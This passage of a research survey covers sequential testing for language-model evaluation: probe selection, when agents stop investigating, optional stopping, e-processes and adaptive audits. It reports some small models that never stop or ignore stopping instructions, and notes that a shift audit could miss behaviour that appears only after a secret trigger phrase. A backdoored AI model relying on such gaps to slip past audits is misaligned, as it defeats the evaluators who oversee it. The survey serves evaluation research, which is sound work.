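The rules so far choose among existing probes. Das and Gupta (2026), in *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing*, also consider which probes to build. In their problem, a user wants to find out which of several known language models they are talking to. Writing a family of prompts or building a simulated environment has a one-off cost, however often it is used. Their framework, TIPTOE, therefore chooses what to build before it plans the sequential test.

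A family of probes may separate only some pairs of candidate models, so the aim is to choose families that together separate every pair at the lowest total cost. Suppose there are three candidates. A set of coding prompts costs 3 and separates the first model from the other two, a set of refusal prompts costs 2 and separates the second from the third, and a simulated office costs 6 and separates all three pairs. The cheapest choice is to build both sets of prompts, for a total of 5. In general, this is a standard computer science problem called weighted set cover.

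To measure how well a probe separates two models, Das and Gupta sort the responses into a few categories and add up the differences in their probabilities. For rates of 10% and 30%, the separation is 0.2 for hits plus 0.2 for clean runs, or 0.4. If some available probe separates each pair of the M candidates by at least η, they show that the tester can identify the model with an error probability of at most δ in no more than

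(M − 1) × ⌈(8/η²) × ln((M − 1)/δ)⌉

runs, where the brackets mean rounding up. Halving the separation roughly quadruples this number. The bound is cautious. For the two rates in the citation example and an error probability of 5%, it gives 150 runs, whereas the sequential test takes about 17 or 23 on average.

Das and Gupta estimate the response probabilities by running every probe on every candidate beforehand, which can take many runs. If a probe's true separation is very close to the required one, its estimated separation may fall on either side by chance, so they allow a gap between the separation they guarantee and the separation they are sure to detect. With five candidates, twenty yes-or-no probes, a gap of 0.2 and a 5% risk of failure, their formula requires 415,000 runs. Doing so many could be worthwhile only if the tester used the results many times. The work is purely theoretical,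 so it does not show how many runs real models would need.

### Who chooses the probes and who stops

The most direct evidence on who should make these decisions comes from a study of computer security alerts, not model behaviour. In *HESP*, Liu and Wang (2026) had language models investigate alerts on a simulated web service. Each alert had one of eight causes, such as an attack, a misconfiguration or a false alarm, and the list of candidates also included "other". The investigator could choose from ten probes, such as reading the login records, each of which used 1 to 3 units of a 10-unit budget.

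Liu and Wang wrote a controller, a program that can take over either decision from the model. It keeps a posterior over the nine candidate causes and runs the probe with the highest expected information gain per unit of cost. It stops when one cause has a posterior of at least 0.8 and at least one current observation has raised that cause's probability. Over four studies, they ran 7,272 investigations with five open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. An investigation counted as a success, or "verified completion", only if it named the right cause and cited an observation that this cause alone could produce.

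In one investigation, the nine candidate causes started with a probability of 0.111 each. The first probe found nothing unusual about the sources of the traffic, which left four causes at 0.238 each. The second found normal requests and left three at 0.327 each. The third found that the administration panel was open to the public without a password. This raised one cause to 0.966, and the controller stopped after using 3 units. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, had proposed reading the login records every time. At the start, that probe was worth 0.51 bits per unit, compared with 1.74 for the one the controller chose.

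Since the posterior jumped from 0.327 to 0.966, a threshold of either 0.5 or 0.95 would have stopped this investigation at the same point. The study therefore gives little guidance on how high a threshold should be. The posterior usually moves more gradually in tests of a language model's behaviour. In the citation example, a single hit raises it only from 0.50 to 0.75.

The controller needs a table of how probable each outcome is under each cause. Liu and Wang filled in these tables by running every probe on cases with known causes and counting the results. With 20 runs per cause in each version of the simulation, all three Qwen models they tested reached a success rate of 1.000. When the models wrote the tables themselves, the rates were 0.069, 0.375 and 0.375, from the smallest model to the largest. The models did better than that when they were given an accurate posterior and chose their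 own probes, with rates of 0.125, 0.750 and 0.889. Five runs per cause were enough to fill in the tables by counting, but the outcomes were nearly deterministic and the cases used for counting came from the same simulator as the test cases.

One of the studies tested each way of choosing the next probe with each way of deciding when to stop. The table gives the share of 72 investigations that succeeded. Where the controller could stop an investigation, the model could still finish first.

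| Who chose the probes | Who could stop | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | 0.083 | 0.903 | 0.861 | 0.000 | 0.889 |
| Model | Model or controller | 0.694 | 0.819 | 0.833 | 0.861 | 0.889 |
| Controller | Model | 0.931 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Controller | Model or controller | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.875 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Random choice | Model or controller | 0.736 | 0.708 | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

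The smaller Llama model never reached a conclusion on its own, so better probes could not help it. In an earlier study, it requested another probe at all 3,389 decisions, even when one cause had a posterior above 0.999 and the prompt stated that no probes were left. Once the controller could stop the investigation, the success rate rose from 0 to 0.917 when the controller chose the probes and to 0.861 when the model chose them. The difference between those two rates could be chance, but the controller's choices halved the cost of probing, from 4.78 units to 2.35.

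The smallest Qwen model had trouble both choosing probes and deciding when to stop. Letting the controller decide when to stop raised the model's success rate from 0.083 to 0.694, and letting it choose the probes as well raised the rate to 0.917. The model's own choices of probe were worse than chance, since replacing them with random ones in the earlier study raised its success rate from 0.083 to 0.639. The two larger Qwen models chose better than chance but not as well as the formula, and random choices lowered their success rates.

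The larger models did best when the controller chose the probes and the models decided when to stop. When the controller could also stop the investigation, six of the 72 investigations with each model failed for the same reason. In each, an intruder was sending hidden traffic through the system that looks up internet addresses, and the controller correctly identified this cause, but only by eliminating the others. Normal results from earlier probes had raised the probability of every cause they did not rule out, which was enough to meet the controller's requirement for a supporting observation. The verifier rejected these verdicts because they cited no evidence that pointed to this cause in particular.

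The verdicts were correct, so a success rate of 0.917 understates how often the controller was right. There is still a good reason to require direct evidence, since elimination works only if the true cause is on the list. Qwen 32B and Llama 70B kept probing until they found direct evidence and succeeded every time, but they used an average of 5.5 and 9.0 units, compared with 2.3 when the controller could also stop. A tester could get the same benefit without relying on the model's judgement by requiring direct evidence in the stopping rule.

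Liu and Wang also ran the controller without a language model, and it again succeeded in 91.7% of cases. They tried a selector that looked two probes ahead, which did better on the tasks they had used to develop it but not on new ones. The other results all come from a single simulation of 24 tasks. They considered checking them against three public security datasets, but found none that could test how well an investigator chooses its probes.

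### Enough evidence and the wrong answer

Stopping at the right time does not help if the investigator then misreads the evidence. In *ROBODX*, Dan (2026) tested this with faults in the navigation software of a simulated robot. The agent could not see the code. It received a list of twelve possible causes, could take measurements of the robot within a budget of 12 units, and then had to name the cause. Of the 94 tasks, 44 had one fault and 50 had two.

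Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right cause on 42 of 94 tasks, 32 with one fault and 10 with two. In 46 of its 52 wrong answers, its measurements were enough to identify the true cause, and 37 of the 52 contradicted something it had observed. Dan applied exact inference to the same measurements and got the right answer on 94% of the tasks. A reference program that chose its probes by expected information gain was right on all 94 tasks and used an average of 12% of its budget, compared with 79% for Opus.

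In one of Dan's examples, a robot had two faults: it steered back towards its route too weakly, and its speed cap was missing. Opus measured the robot's top speed on a long straight, found that it stayed within the rated limit, and concluded that the cap was probably still there. But another line of code also limited the speed, so the robot would have stayed within the limit with or without the cap. Opus used its whole budget and named only the weak steering, with a confidence of 0.5.

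Opus did not know what each probe would return under each explanation, the same information that Liu and Wang's models had failed to supply. Giving it every available measurement raised its success rate only from 45% to 54%, while giving it a tool that simulated the result of any probe under any cause raised the rate to 100%. Dan also showed four models the same measurements without letting them choose any. They were right on 27 to 38 tasks, and on 89 to 94 when they also saw the simulated results for every cause. Using their own predictions of those results did not detectably help.

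The task may understate the models' ability, because the prompt left out the possibility that a cause could consist of two faults. Opus named only one of the two faults on 16 of the 50 two-fault tasks. But it also made 12 mistakes on the 44 single-fault tasks, where the omission would not have mattered.

### Useless results and further queries

An investigator may also need to stop when a probe produces nothing of value. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to answer with a search tool that sometimes failed and returned irrelevant paragraphs. The agents had eight actions per question. After each search, the researchers asked a separate copy of the agent whether the result was useful, so that asking could not affect what the original agent did next.

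Where the researchers recorded the agents' judgements, the agents called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of its own accord. When the researchers made it answer, it got 114 right.

An agent that stops after a fixed number of steps can seem to be responding to evidence, because useless results also accumulate over time. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared agents at the same step. If stopping depends on the evidence, an agent that has seen only useless results should stop more often than one that found something useful earlier. On their own, the four open models they tested stopped less often when they had seen only useless results.

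Further instructions mostly changed when the models answered. When the prompt stated the budget, the smaller models tended to answer on their last action. Doubling the budget from 8 actions to 16 made them answer on the sixteenth, with no gain in success. Showing them a running count of useless results did not make them use it to decide when to stop. When the prompt told the models to answer after five useless results, only two of the four open models followed the rule, and only partly. Enforcing the rule in the surrounding software worked. After five useless results in a row, the software removed every option except answering. Average success over six patterns of tool failure rose by 0.026 to 0.097 for the open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the stopping point no longer changed with the budget.

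Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception, because its stopping followed the evidence to some extent without prompting. It still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it, and enforcing the rule raised its success with a permanently failing tool from 0.40 to 0.51. But a limit of five is not right for every tool. The tools in the main experiments either recovered after at most three failures or never recovered. If a tool took longer to recover, the rule could stop the model just too early.

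### What to leave to an automated auditor

None of these experiments tested an automated auditor, a language model that investigates another model's behaviour, but an auditor has to make the same decisions. The case for putting the stopping rule in ordinary code is strong for small models, some of which rarely stop without it. For larger models the case rests more on cost, since some of them reached better-supported verdicts when they could continue. A sensible arrangement would let the auditor request more probes after reaching the threshold, up to the cap, but not declare a result before reaching the threshold. In Liu and Wang's study, the largest Qwen model finished before the controller in three investigations and named the wrong cause each time.

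The auditor should not supply the outcome probabilities from its own judgement either. A tester could instead estimate them by running each probe on models known to have each suspected property, for example through training, and counting the responses. This would take far more runs than it did for security alerts, where twenty were plenty because an outcome had a probability of 0.995 under one cause and 0.005 under the others. For a behaviour that appears in 30% of runs, twenty runs leave an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points either way, which is too much to distinguish it from one that appears in 10%. The trained models may also respond differently from the model under test.

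That leaves the auditor to suggest explanations, write new probes and read the outputs, which a formula cannot do. Liu and Wang did not measure how well models read raw evidence, because their simulator turned every result into a simple label such as "normal". An auditor has to decide for itself whether a long transcript shows deception or just a mistake, and any error in that judgement directly affects the posterior.

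A tester who lets the auditor decide when to stop can check its decisions by doubling the cap on a sample of cases. If the auditor is responding to the evidence, it should stop at about the same point as before in most of them. If it keeps going until the new cap, as the smaller models did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the cap determines when it stops.

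## Does stopping on the evidence make the result unreliable?

A tester who stops as soon as the results look convincing may be stopping on a lucky streak. Statisticians call this optional stopping and have argued about it since the 1940s. It invalidates an ordinary significance test. It does not change a posterior, but a tester who relies on the posterior can still err often when a model's true rate is close to the limit. Another measure of evidence, the e-process, has an error guarantee that holds no matter when the tester stops.

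### Checking a p-value after every run

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, for instance that a model invents citations in at most 10% of its runs. The tester calculates a p-value, the probability of at least as many runs with invented citations as observed if the true rate were 10%. If the p-value is below 0.05, the tester usually rejects the null hypothesis.

Suppose the true rate is exactly 10%. A tester who checks once, after 20 runs, needs at least five hits to reject that rate, which has a probability of 4.3%. A tester who checks after every run can also reject it after two hits in the first three runs, three in the first eight or four in the first fourteen, which raises the probability of a false alarm within 20 runs to 9.1%. Deng, Lu and Chen (2016), in *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain*, point out that the probability of a false alarm approaches 100%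 as the number of observations grows.

This happens because a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a fixed number of standard errors from the null hypothesis. As the sample grows, the observed rate gets closer to the true rate, but the standard error shrinks too. The gap between the two rates, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating and eventually exceeds any fixed number. A tester who keeps sampling long enough can therefore reject any null hypothesis of this kind, even when it is true.

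The practice is common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. It also describes a well-known study of "power posing". The lead author later disavowed the study's conclusion, partly because the team had checked the effect while the study was running, which the author recalled had seemed like a way to save money. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) reports the same inflation of false alarms for Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two rates, such as the failure rates of two models.

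### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians accept the stopping rule principle, which holds that conclusions should depend on the data and not on the rule that ended data collection. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, trace the principle to Barnard's work in the late 1940s. They also quote Edwards and colleagues, who in 1963 approved of collecting data "until a point has been proven or disproven".

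In the citation example, the scores hit, clean, clean, hit, clean, hit, hit give the 30% hypothesis a posterior of 0.97. The tester may have planned seven runs or stopped because the posterior passed 0.95. Under either rule, the probability of stopping at run seven given these scores is 1, whichever hypothesis is true, so the stopping rule does not affect the likelihood ratio. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) concludes that experimenters cannot fool anyone by hiding their stopping rule, provided they report a Bayes factor. The Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio, with the likelihood averaged over the prior where a hypothesis covers a range of values.

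So far this shows only that the posterior stays the same. Deng and colleagues prove that it is also right. Every sequence of scores on which a test stops with a likelihood ratio of K is K times as probable under H₁ as under H₀, so the total probability of these sequences is also K times as high under H₁. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, H₁ is therefore true in K of every K + 1 tests that stop at this ratio. The argument works for any stopping rule that uses only the results so far.

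They also ran 100,000 simulated experiments, half with no effect and half with a small one, and declared an effect when the odds in its favour reached 9 to 1:

| | One check after 100 observations | Check after every observation, up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of experiments without an effect that declared one | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| Share of declared effects that were false | 3.7% | 9% |
| Share of real effects found | 46.5% | 59.9% |

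Constant checking more than tripled the rate of false alarms, as critics of optional stopping would expect. But odds of 9 to 1 allow for one false declaration in ten, and the actual share stayed below that. The tests also found more of the real effects, with about 55 observations on average instead of 100. Critics and defenders disagree largely because critics measure errors as a share of the experiments without an effect, while defenders measure them as a share of the declarations.

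The guarantee does not cover every kind of early stopping. Deng and colleagues exclude a tester who looks back over the finished data and reports the moment when the evidence was strongest. They also exclude a team that keeps changing a product and retesting it until one test succeeds, then counts only the data from that last test.

### What the reply leaves open

The Bayesian guarantee holds on average over the prior. If a tester applies a posterior threshold of 0.95 to many models whose rates are distributed as the prior assumes, at most 5% of the decisions will be wrong. The guarantee does not set this limit for a model with one particular rate.

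De Heide and Grünwald (2017) show the difference with simulations in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*. They first repeated a 2014 experiment by Rouder, which drew each simulated effect from the prior. The posterior odds were correct, even when sampling stopped as soon as they reached 10 to 1. They then kept the true effect fixed, using the example of a fertiliser that raises the average height of wheat from 1 metre to 1.3 metres. The posterior odds were slightly off with a fixed sample size, but with optional stopping they were much too high on average in the tests that stopped early. Other plausible effects gave similar results.

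A defender of Rouder could reply that fixing the effect changes the question, because a posterior is not meant to be correct for each effect separately. De Heide and Grünwald accept this for someone who truly believes the prior, but doubt that many users do. The default prior in the wheat example would give a probability of more than one in twenty that a fertiliser makes corn at least six metres taller. Another popular prior, used for an unknown rate, puts about ten times as much probability within 0.01 of 0 or 1 as between 0.49 and 0.51. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians about this prior, and most refused a bet that it made favourable.

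For language models, a prior with most of its weight near 0 and 1 may be more accurate, since many prompts get the same result on nearly every run. A tester can check this against earlier models, much as Deng and colleagues recommend learning the prior from past experiments. Such a prior is reliable only to the extent that the new model resembles the old ones.

De Heide and Grünwald found a worse problem with priors that depend on the planned number of observations. If the tester can stop at any time, it is unclear which prior to use, so the posterior is not well defined.

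### Two exact rates, and a rate at the limit

When the test compares two exact rates, the tester gets both kinds of guarantee. If the true rate is 10%, the likelihood ratio for 30% has at most a 1/19 (5.3%) chance of reaching 19, however long the test runs. This follows from the argument behind Wald's upper bound. Within the first 20 runs, the chance is 2.3%, compared with 9.1% for the p-value.

The minimum likelihood ratio suggested earlier to protect against strong priors is therefore useful here too. A ratio of 19 limits false declarations to 1 in 19 whatever the prior, while a ratio of 3 limits them only to 1 in 3.

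The result is very different if the tester wants to know whether the rate is above 20% and gives every rate from 0 to 1 the same prior probability. Suppose the true rate is exactly 20%, so "above 20%" is false. After r hits in n runs, the posterior probability that the rate is above 20% equals the probability of at most r hits in n + 1 runs of a model with a rate of exactly 20%. One minus the p-value is the probability of fewer than r hits in n runs of the same model. These two probabilities are nearly equal, so the posterior behaves like one minus the p-value and is certain to cross 0.95 eventually.

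With this prior, 20% of tests cross on the first run, because a single hit is enough, and 33% have crossed by run 20. A prior with less weight above the limit would prevent the very early crossings, but the data eventually outweigh any prior that spreads smoothly over rates on both sides of the limit. A cap also lowers the error rate, but not back to 5%.

This does not contradict the theorem of Deng and colleagues, because the flat prior gives a rate of exactly 20% zero probability, so errors there do not affect the average. But testers often set a limit close to the rates they expect to find. For a model just below the limit, a false crossing is no longer certain but can still be likely.

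Hendriksen and colleagues explain that if the null hypothesis is a single exact rate, the bound on false alarms holds for a Bayes factor with a prior fixed in advance. If the null hypothesis covers a range of rates, the bound usually holds only on average over that range. They consider this average guarantee acceptable for exploration but advise caution when much depends on the decision.

### Testing by betting

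An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the tester stops, for every rate in the null hypothesis. Ramdas and colleagues describe it as the money of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the null hypothesis, reinvesting everything each time. If the null hypothesis is true, the odds are fair and the gambler cannot expect to make a profit, so a large profit is evidence against the null hypothesis. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) proposes reporting the outcomes of such bets instead of p-values, on the grounds that p-values are too complicated for a wide audience.

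In the citation example, let the null hypothesis be that the rate is 10%. At fair odds, each unit bet on a hit then returns 10 units if there is a hit, and each unit bet on a clean run returns 1.11 if the run is clean. A gambler who suspects a rate of 30% puts 30% of the money on a hit and 70% on a clean run. A hit multiplies the money by 3 and a clean run multiplies it by 0.78. Using the seven scores from before:

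| Run | Score | Money after the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | hit | 3.00 |
| 2 | clean | 2.33 |
| 3 | clean | 1.81 |
| 4 | hit | 5.44 |
| 5 | clean | 4.23 |
| 6 | hit | 12.70 |
| 7 | hit | 38.11 |

If the true rate is 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, which is 1. The multipliers are also the likelihood ratios from the original test, so the gambler's money is the likelihood ratio for 30% against 10%. Ramdas and colleagues note that, if the true rate is 30%, no other way of betting makes the logarithm of the money grow faster on average. A gambler could instead bet everything on a hit, but one clean run would leave nothing to bet with, and no later evidence could then count against the null hypothesis.

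The money reaches 20 with a probability of at most 5% if the null hypothesis is true. To prove this, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 or at some cap, whichever comes first. Every bet is fair, so the expected amount at that point is at most 1. Let p be the probability of having reached 20. Since the money is never negative, the expected amount is at least 20 × p, so p is at most 1/20. The cap can be as large as one likes, so the bound also holds without a cap. For any error probability α:

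P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

This is Ville's inequality, published in 1939. It holds even if the experimenter checks the results after every run and stops for any reason, including lost interest or a budget cut.

The same method works for the 20% limit. The tester bets at odds that are fair for a rate of exactly 20% but splits the money according to a higher rate, such as 30%. A hit then multiplies the money by 1.5 and a clean run multiplies it by 0.875. The expected multiplier is 1 if the true rate is 20% and lower if the true rate is lower, so the bound holds for every rate up to the limit. A tester unsure which higher rate to bet on can divide the starting money among several. For more complicated null hypotheses, Ramdas and colleagues let the gambler play a separate game against each possibility and count only the smallest amount won.

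This method can take a long time to reach a decision. If the true rate is only slightly above 20%, the money grows very slowly, and a bet on 30% may even lose. A posterior threshold might have given a wrong answer in that time. A large e-process value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but a small value does not establish that the null is true. To conclude that a rate is low, the tester has to bet against the hypothesis that it is high.

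Researchers have begun to use e-processes to test AI models. For instance, *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026) offers a protocol for stopping early when each query to a model costs money.

### Extending or redirecting a test

A tester who uses e-values, the values of such bets, can also extend a test after seeing a disappointing result. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the example of a scientist who tosses a coin 280 times to learn whether it is fair or comes up heads about 60% of the time. At error probabilities of 5%, the best fixed test rejects fairness if at least 154 tosses are heads. If there are fewer, the scientist cannot toss the coin some more and repeat the test, because the original plan has used up the 5%. A scientist using e-values can instead multiply the one from the first tosses by the one from the new tosses and keep the guarantee. Similarly, a tester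 who reaches the cap with 12.70 units can continue from there if more budget becomes available.

This is justified because each new bet is fair, whatever happened before. Ville's inequality alone does not justify it, as *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) points out. The gambler may even switch to a different experiment. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) contrasts betting with older methods, under which an honest account of an opportunistic search has to include what the researcher would have done after every possible result. A gambler only has to place each bet before looking at the outcome and risk no more than the money left from earlier bets.

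The last condition rules out starting again with a fresh unit after a loss. Suppose a tester runs a separate test on each of twenty prompts, all with a true rate of 10%, and reports only the one that succeeds. Each test has up to a 5.3% chance of falsely reaching a ratio of 19, so the chance that at least one does could be as high as 66%. The tester could instead divide one unit equally among the prompts and add up the winnings, but then a single prompt's share would have to grow 400-fold to bring the total to 20 by itself.

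### An auditor who chooses every probe

The freedom to change direction matters most when an auditor looks for a model's weaknesses and uses each result to decide what to try next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies testing by betting to such audits. The paper defines a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of all inputs and on which the model's average score is below a limit q. In the main experiments, ε is 5% and q is 0.83 or 0.85.

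They test two null hypotheses at once:

- **The model's null** is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means the audit has found evidence of one.
- **The auditor's null** is that, at some point within its first m probes, the auditor settles on failing groups, and every group it chooses from then on scores below q. Rejecting it means the model has passed this audit.

For each probe, the auditor chooses a group, draws an input from it at random and scores the model's output. To test the model's null, the auditor bets on failure at odds that would be fair if the average score were exactly q. For example, if q is 0.85 and the auditor bets as if the pass rate were 55%, a failure multiplies the auditor's money by 3 and a pass multiplies it by about 0.65. If the model's null is true, every group the auditor could choose has an average score of at least q, so no bet has a positive expected profit.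 The auditor can therefore choose groups by any method, including a hunch, as long as each choice comes before the probe's result.

Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's null can do better than chance before probe m, because until then an auditor that has found nothing may still be about to find a failure mode. From probe m, the auditor's null has its own e-process, which grows when the model scores well. Testing stops when either e-process reaches 20. The two nulls cannot both be true, because an auditor cannot settle on a failing group if there is none. The chance of rejecting a true null therefore stays within 5% without correcting for running two tests.

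But both nulls can be false if the model has a failure mode and the auditor never settles on it. Rejecting the auditor's null is then correct, and the model passes despite its weakness. Strictly, the auditor's null is also false if the auditor finds a failing group and later samples from an adequate one. A pass is therefore a result about one auditor's search, and a weak auditor will pass almost any model.

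A theorem in the paper gives a condition under which passing the audit would certify, in the limit, that the model has no failure mode. The auditor must be consistent, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the groups it chooses eventually score below q and stay there. For such an auditor, as m grows without limit, the auditor's null is true exactly when the model's null is false. If the auditor settles on a failing group, then a failure mode exists, and the converse follows from the definition of consistency. But a real audit stops after a finite number of probes, and a pass alone cannot confirm that the auditor would have found a failure mode in time.

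### What the audits found

Zhou and colleagues first used 448 difficult science questions with simulated right and wrong answers. In three versions, the model was weak at chemistry, with accuracies of 25–40%, 50–75% or 60–77% depending on the level of the question. In a fourth version, the model had no failure mode. The limit was 85%, m was 40, and each audit could use up to 250 questions. They repeated every audit 100 times.

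The adaptive auditor had no information about the subject of a question. It trained small neural networks on the text of the questions already scored and used them to predict where the model would fail. It detected the failure modes much more often than auditors that fixed their sampling plan in advance. Those auditors often passed the weak models.

The method of betting mattered too. The best of the four that Zhou and colleagues tried adjusted its guess of the failure rate as results came in, and spread its initial money over many possible starting times. Spreading the money keeps some of it for later, which helps because an auditor usually begins by testing groups on which the model does well. A gambler who bets everything from the first probe loses most of the money before the auditor finds a weakness.

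The paper's summary reports conclusions with as few as 20 observations. In the science experiment, the audits that finished after 15–25 observations used an auditor that already knew the failure mode. They show how quickly a tester can confirm a well-founded suspicion rather than discover an unknown weakness. An audit with m set at 40 also cannot end in a pass that early.

When the model had no failure mode, every method passed it at a high rate and none reported a false failure. This was an easy test of the error guarantee, because the simulated accuracy was at or above the limit for every type of question. A harder test would use a model that does well on every large group but fails on a few scattered questions. The guarantee holds only if the auditor draws questions at random from a group that makes up at least 5% of inputs, but in this experiment it usually picked the single question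 with the lowest predicted accuracy. If the failures were scattered, it could report a failure mode even though no group of that size was failing.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 items, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories and was below the limit of 83% in eleven of them. The same betting method again detected failures most often and with the fewest annotations, apart from an auditor that knew in advance which categories were weak. The adaptive auditor learned to sample weak categories more often, and the correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84. Zhou and colleagues tested only automated auditors, so results may differ for people, or for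 people working with AI agents.

### Why these probes cannot give an average

An audit of this kind can establish that a model has a weakness, but not how often the model fails overall. Suppose a model fails on 30% of one type of request, which makes up 5% of users' requests, and on 0.5% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is about 2%. An auditor who finds the weak type and sends it 40 of 50 probes will see about 12 failures, or 24%. An auditor who divided the probes differently could get 2% or 30% from the same model.

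If the auditor had chosen each probe at random with recorded probabilities, and every request had some chance of selection, a statistician could correct for the uneven sampling by giving less weight to the requests the auditor favoured. An auditor who follows hunches has no such probabilities to record. The greedy algorithm of Kher and colleagues avoids the problem by estimating the rate for each prompt in a fixed set separately, so running one prompt more often makes its estimate more precise without giving it more weight in the total.

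Stopping on the evidence distorts a simple average even with only one prompt. In the citation test, a tester who declares 30% after three straight hits has observed a rate of 100%, and one who declares 10% after twelve clean runs has observed 0%. Both declarations may be right, but neither observed rate is a good estimate of the true rate.

A tester who also needs an estimate can use a confidence sequence, a range of rates recalculated after every run. With at least 95% probability, the range contains the true rate after every run, so the tester can stop at any time. Ramdas and colleagues build one by running an e-process against every possible rate and keeping the rates whose e-process has not reached 20. When the estimate is the main aim, it may make more sense to stop once it is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's method for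 doing this. To estimate an average over users' requests, the tester still needs a random sample of those requests, separate from the probes the auditor chose.

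## How many probes do sequential tests save on language models?

Sequential tests of language models have stopped after 3% to 100% of their planned probes. The percentage depends mostly on what the tester wanted to find out and how large the planned test was.

### Deciding and measuring

A tester can stop once a question is decided, such as whether a rate is 10% or 30%, or once an estimate of the rate is precise enough. Pilditch calls these inference-based and precision-based stopping. The sequential test in the citation example needs about 17 or 23 runs on average, depending on which rate is true. Measuring the rate to within 2.5 percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 1,290 runs if the true rate is 30% and about 550 if it is 10%.

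Deciding whether a rate is above or below a limit takes longer when the true rate is close to the limit, but estimating a yes-or-no rate takes longest near 50%, where the scores vary most, regardless of the limit. If a model invents citations in half its runs, a tester will soon see that the rate is above 20%, but would need about 1,540 runs to measure it to within 2.5 points. An estimate of 21%, give or take 2.5 points, is fairly precise but doesn't settle whether the rate is above 20%.

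### Has the model changed?

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for a company or regulator that has approved one version of a model and wants to know whether a later version behaves differently. The tester sends each prompt to both versions and scores both outputs from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the two score distributions differ by no more than a tolerance, ε.

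The test uses an e-process. A small neural network, φ, learns from the earlier prompts to convert scores into numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, with higher numbers for scores typical of the old version. After each new prompt, the gambler's money is multiplied by:

(1 + φ(old version's score) − φ(new version's score)) / e^ε

Richter and colleagues define the distance between the versions as the largest average difference that any permitted network could produce between the two φ terms. If this distance is at most ε, the expected multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1. The tester reports a change when the money reaches 20, so the probability of a false report is at most 5%.

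This distance has no everyday meaning, which makes the tolerance hard to choose. Richter and colleagues set it by measuring a change they considered acceptable. In one case, they changed a model's temperature and a few other sampling settings, and measured a distance of 0.0038 between the outputs before and after.

They first tested with no tolerance. They took three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained them further on harmful answers to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered versions of each. Each test could use up to 2,000 prompts. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. When both sets of outputs came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models.

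They then trained Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, such as writing code and classifying text, which made its outputs more toxic on average. With a low tolerance, the test detected all five altered models in all 24 repetitions, using up to 4,000 prompts each time. It detected changes less often as the tolerance approached the actual distance. For one of the models, 3 of 24 tests still reported a change at two settings where the tolerance was above the estimated distance. Those reports may have been correct. The estimated distances for some of the other altered models kept rising as the researchers used more data, so this model's true distance may have been above the tolerance.

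The quickest result came from a large difference in translation scores between Llama 3, which averaged 0.17, and a model built for many languages, which scored 0.30. The tolerance was the distance caused by adding worked examples to Llama 3's prompt, and nearly all of the 32 tests detected the difference after 100 prompts. Detecting the toxicity changes usually took hundreds of prompts. The test could miss a change that appears only after a secret trigger phrase, because ordinary prompts would not contain the phrase.

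### Which of two models is better?

The number of probes needed to compare two models depends on how far apart they are. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, using stored answers from 206 models that handle both images and text. The full benchmark has about 14,400 questions from six datasets.

They used group sequential testing, a method common in drug trials, which checks the results after each batch of observations. To allow for the repeated checks, it requires a larger difference than a single test would. With ten planned checks, for example, the difference must exceed 2.56 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. The tester has to fix the maximum number of checks beforehand, which an e-process does not require.

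Arviv and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs from the 50 best models and stopped each comparison when the difference became statistically significant. Pairs more than 2 points apart on a 100-point scale usually needed no more than 40% of the questions. About 24% of the pairs, typically those less than 1.2 points apart, showed no significant difference even after the whole benchmark.

A tester who considers such small gaps unimportant can add a second rule and declare two models equivalent if they are within, say, 2 points of each other. In the experiment, this greatly reduced the number of questions for pairs that were almost tied, but other pairs remain difficult. If the whole confidence interval must lie within the 2-point margin, the hardest gap is about 1 point, because the interval must narrow to 1 point on either side of the estimate before the tester can call the models different or equivalent.

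The saving is also smaller when the tester compares similar models. Arviv and colleagues simulated a team that would replace its model only if the new one was at least 2 points better. They drew both models from the top 15 and stopped each comparison when such an improvement was either established or unlikely. The comparisons used 63% of the questions on average.

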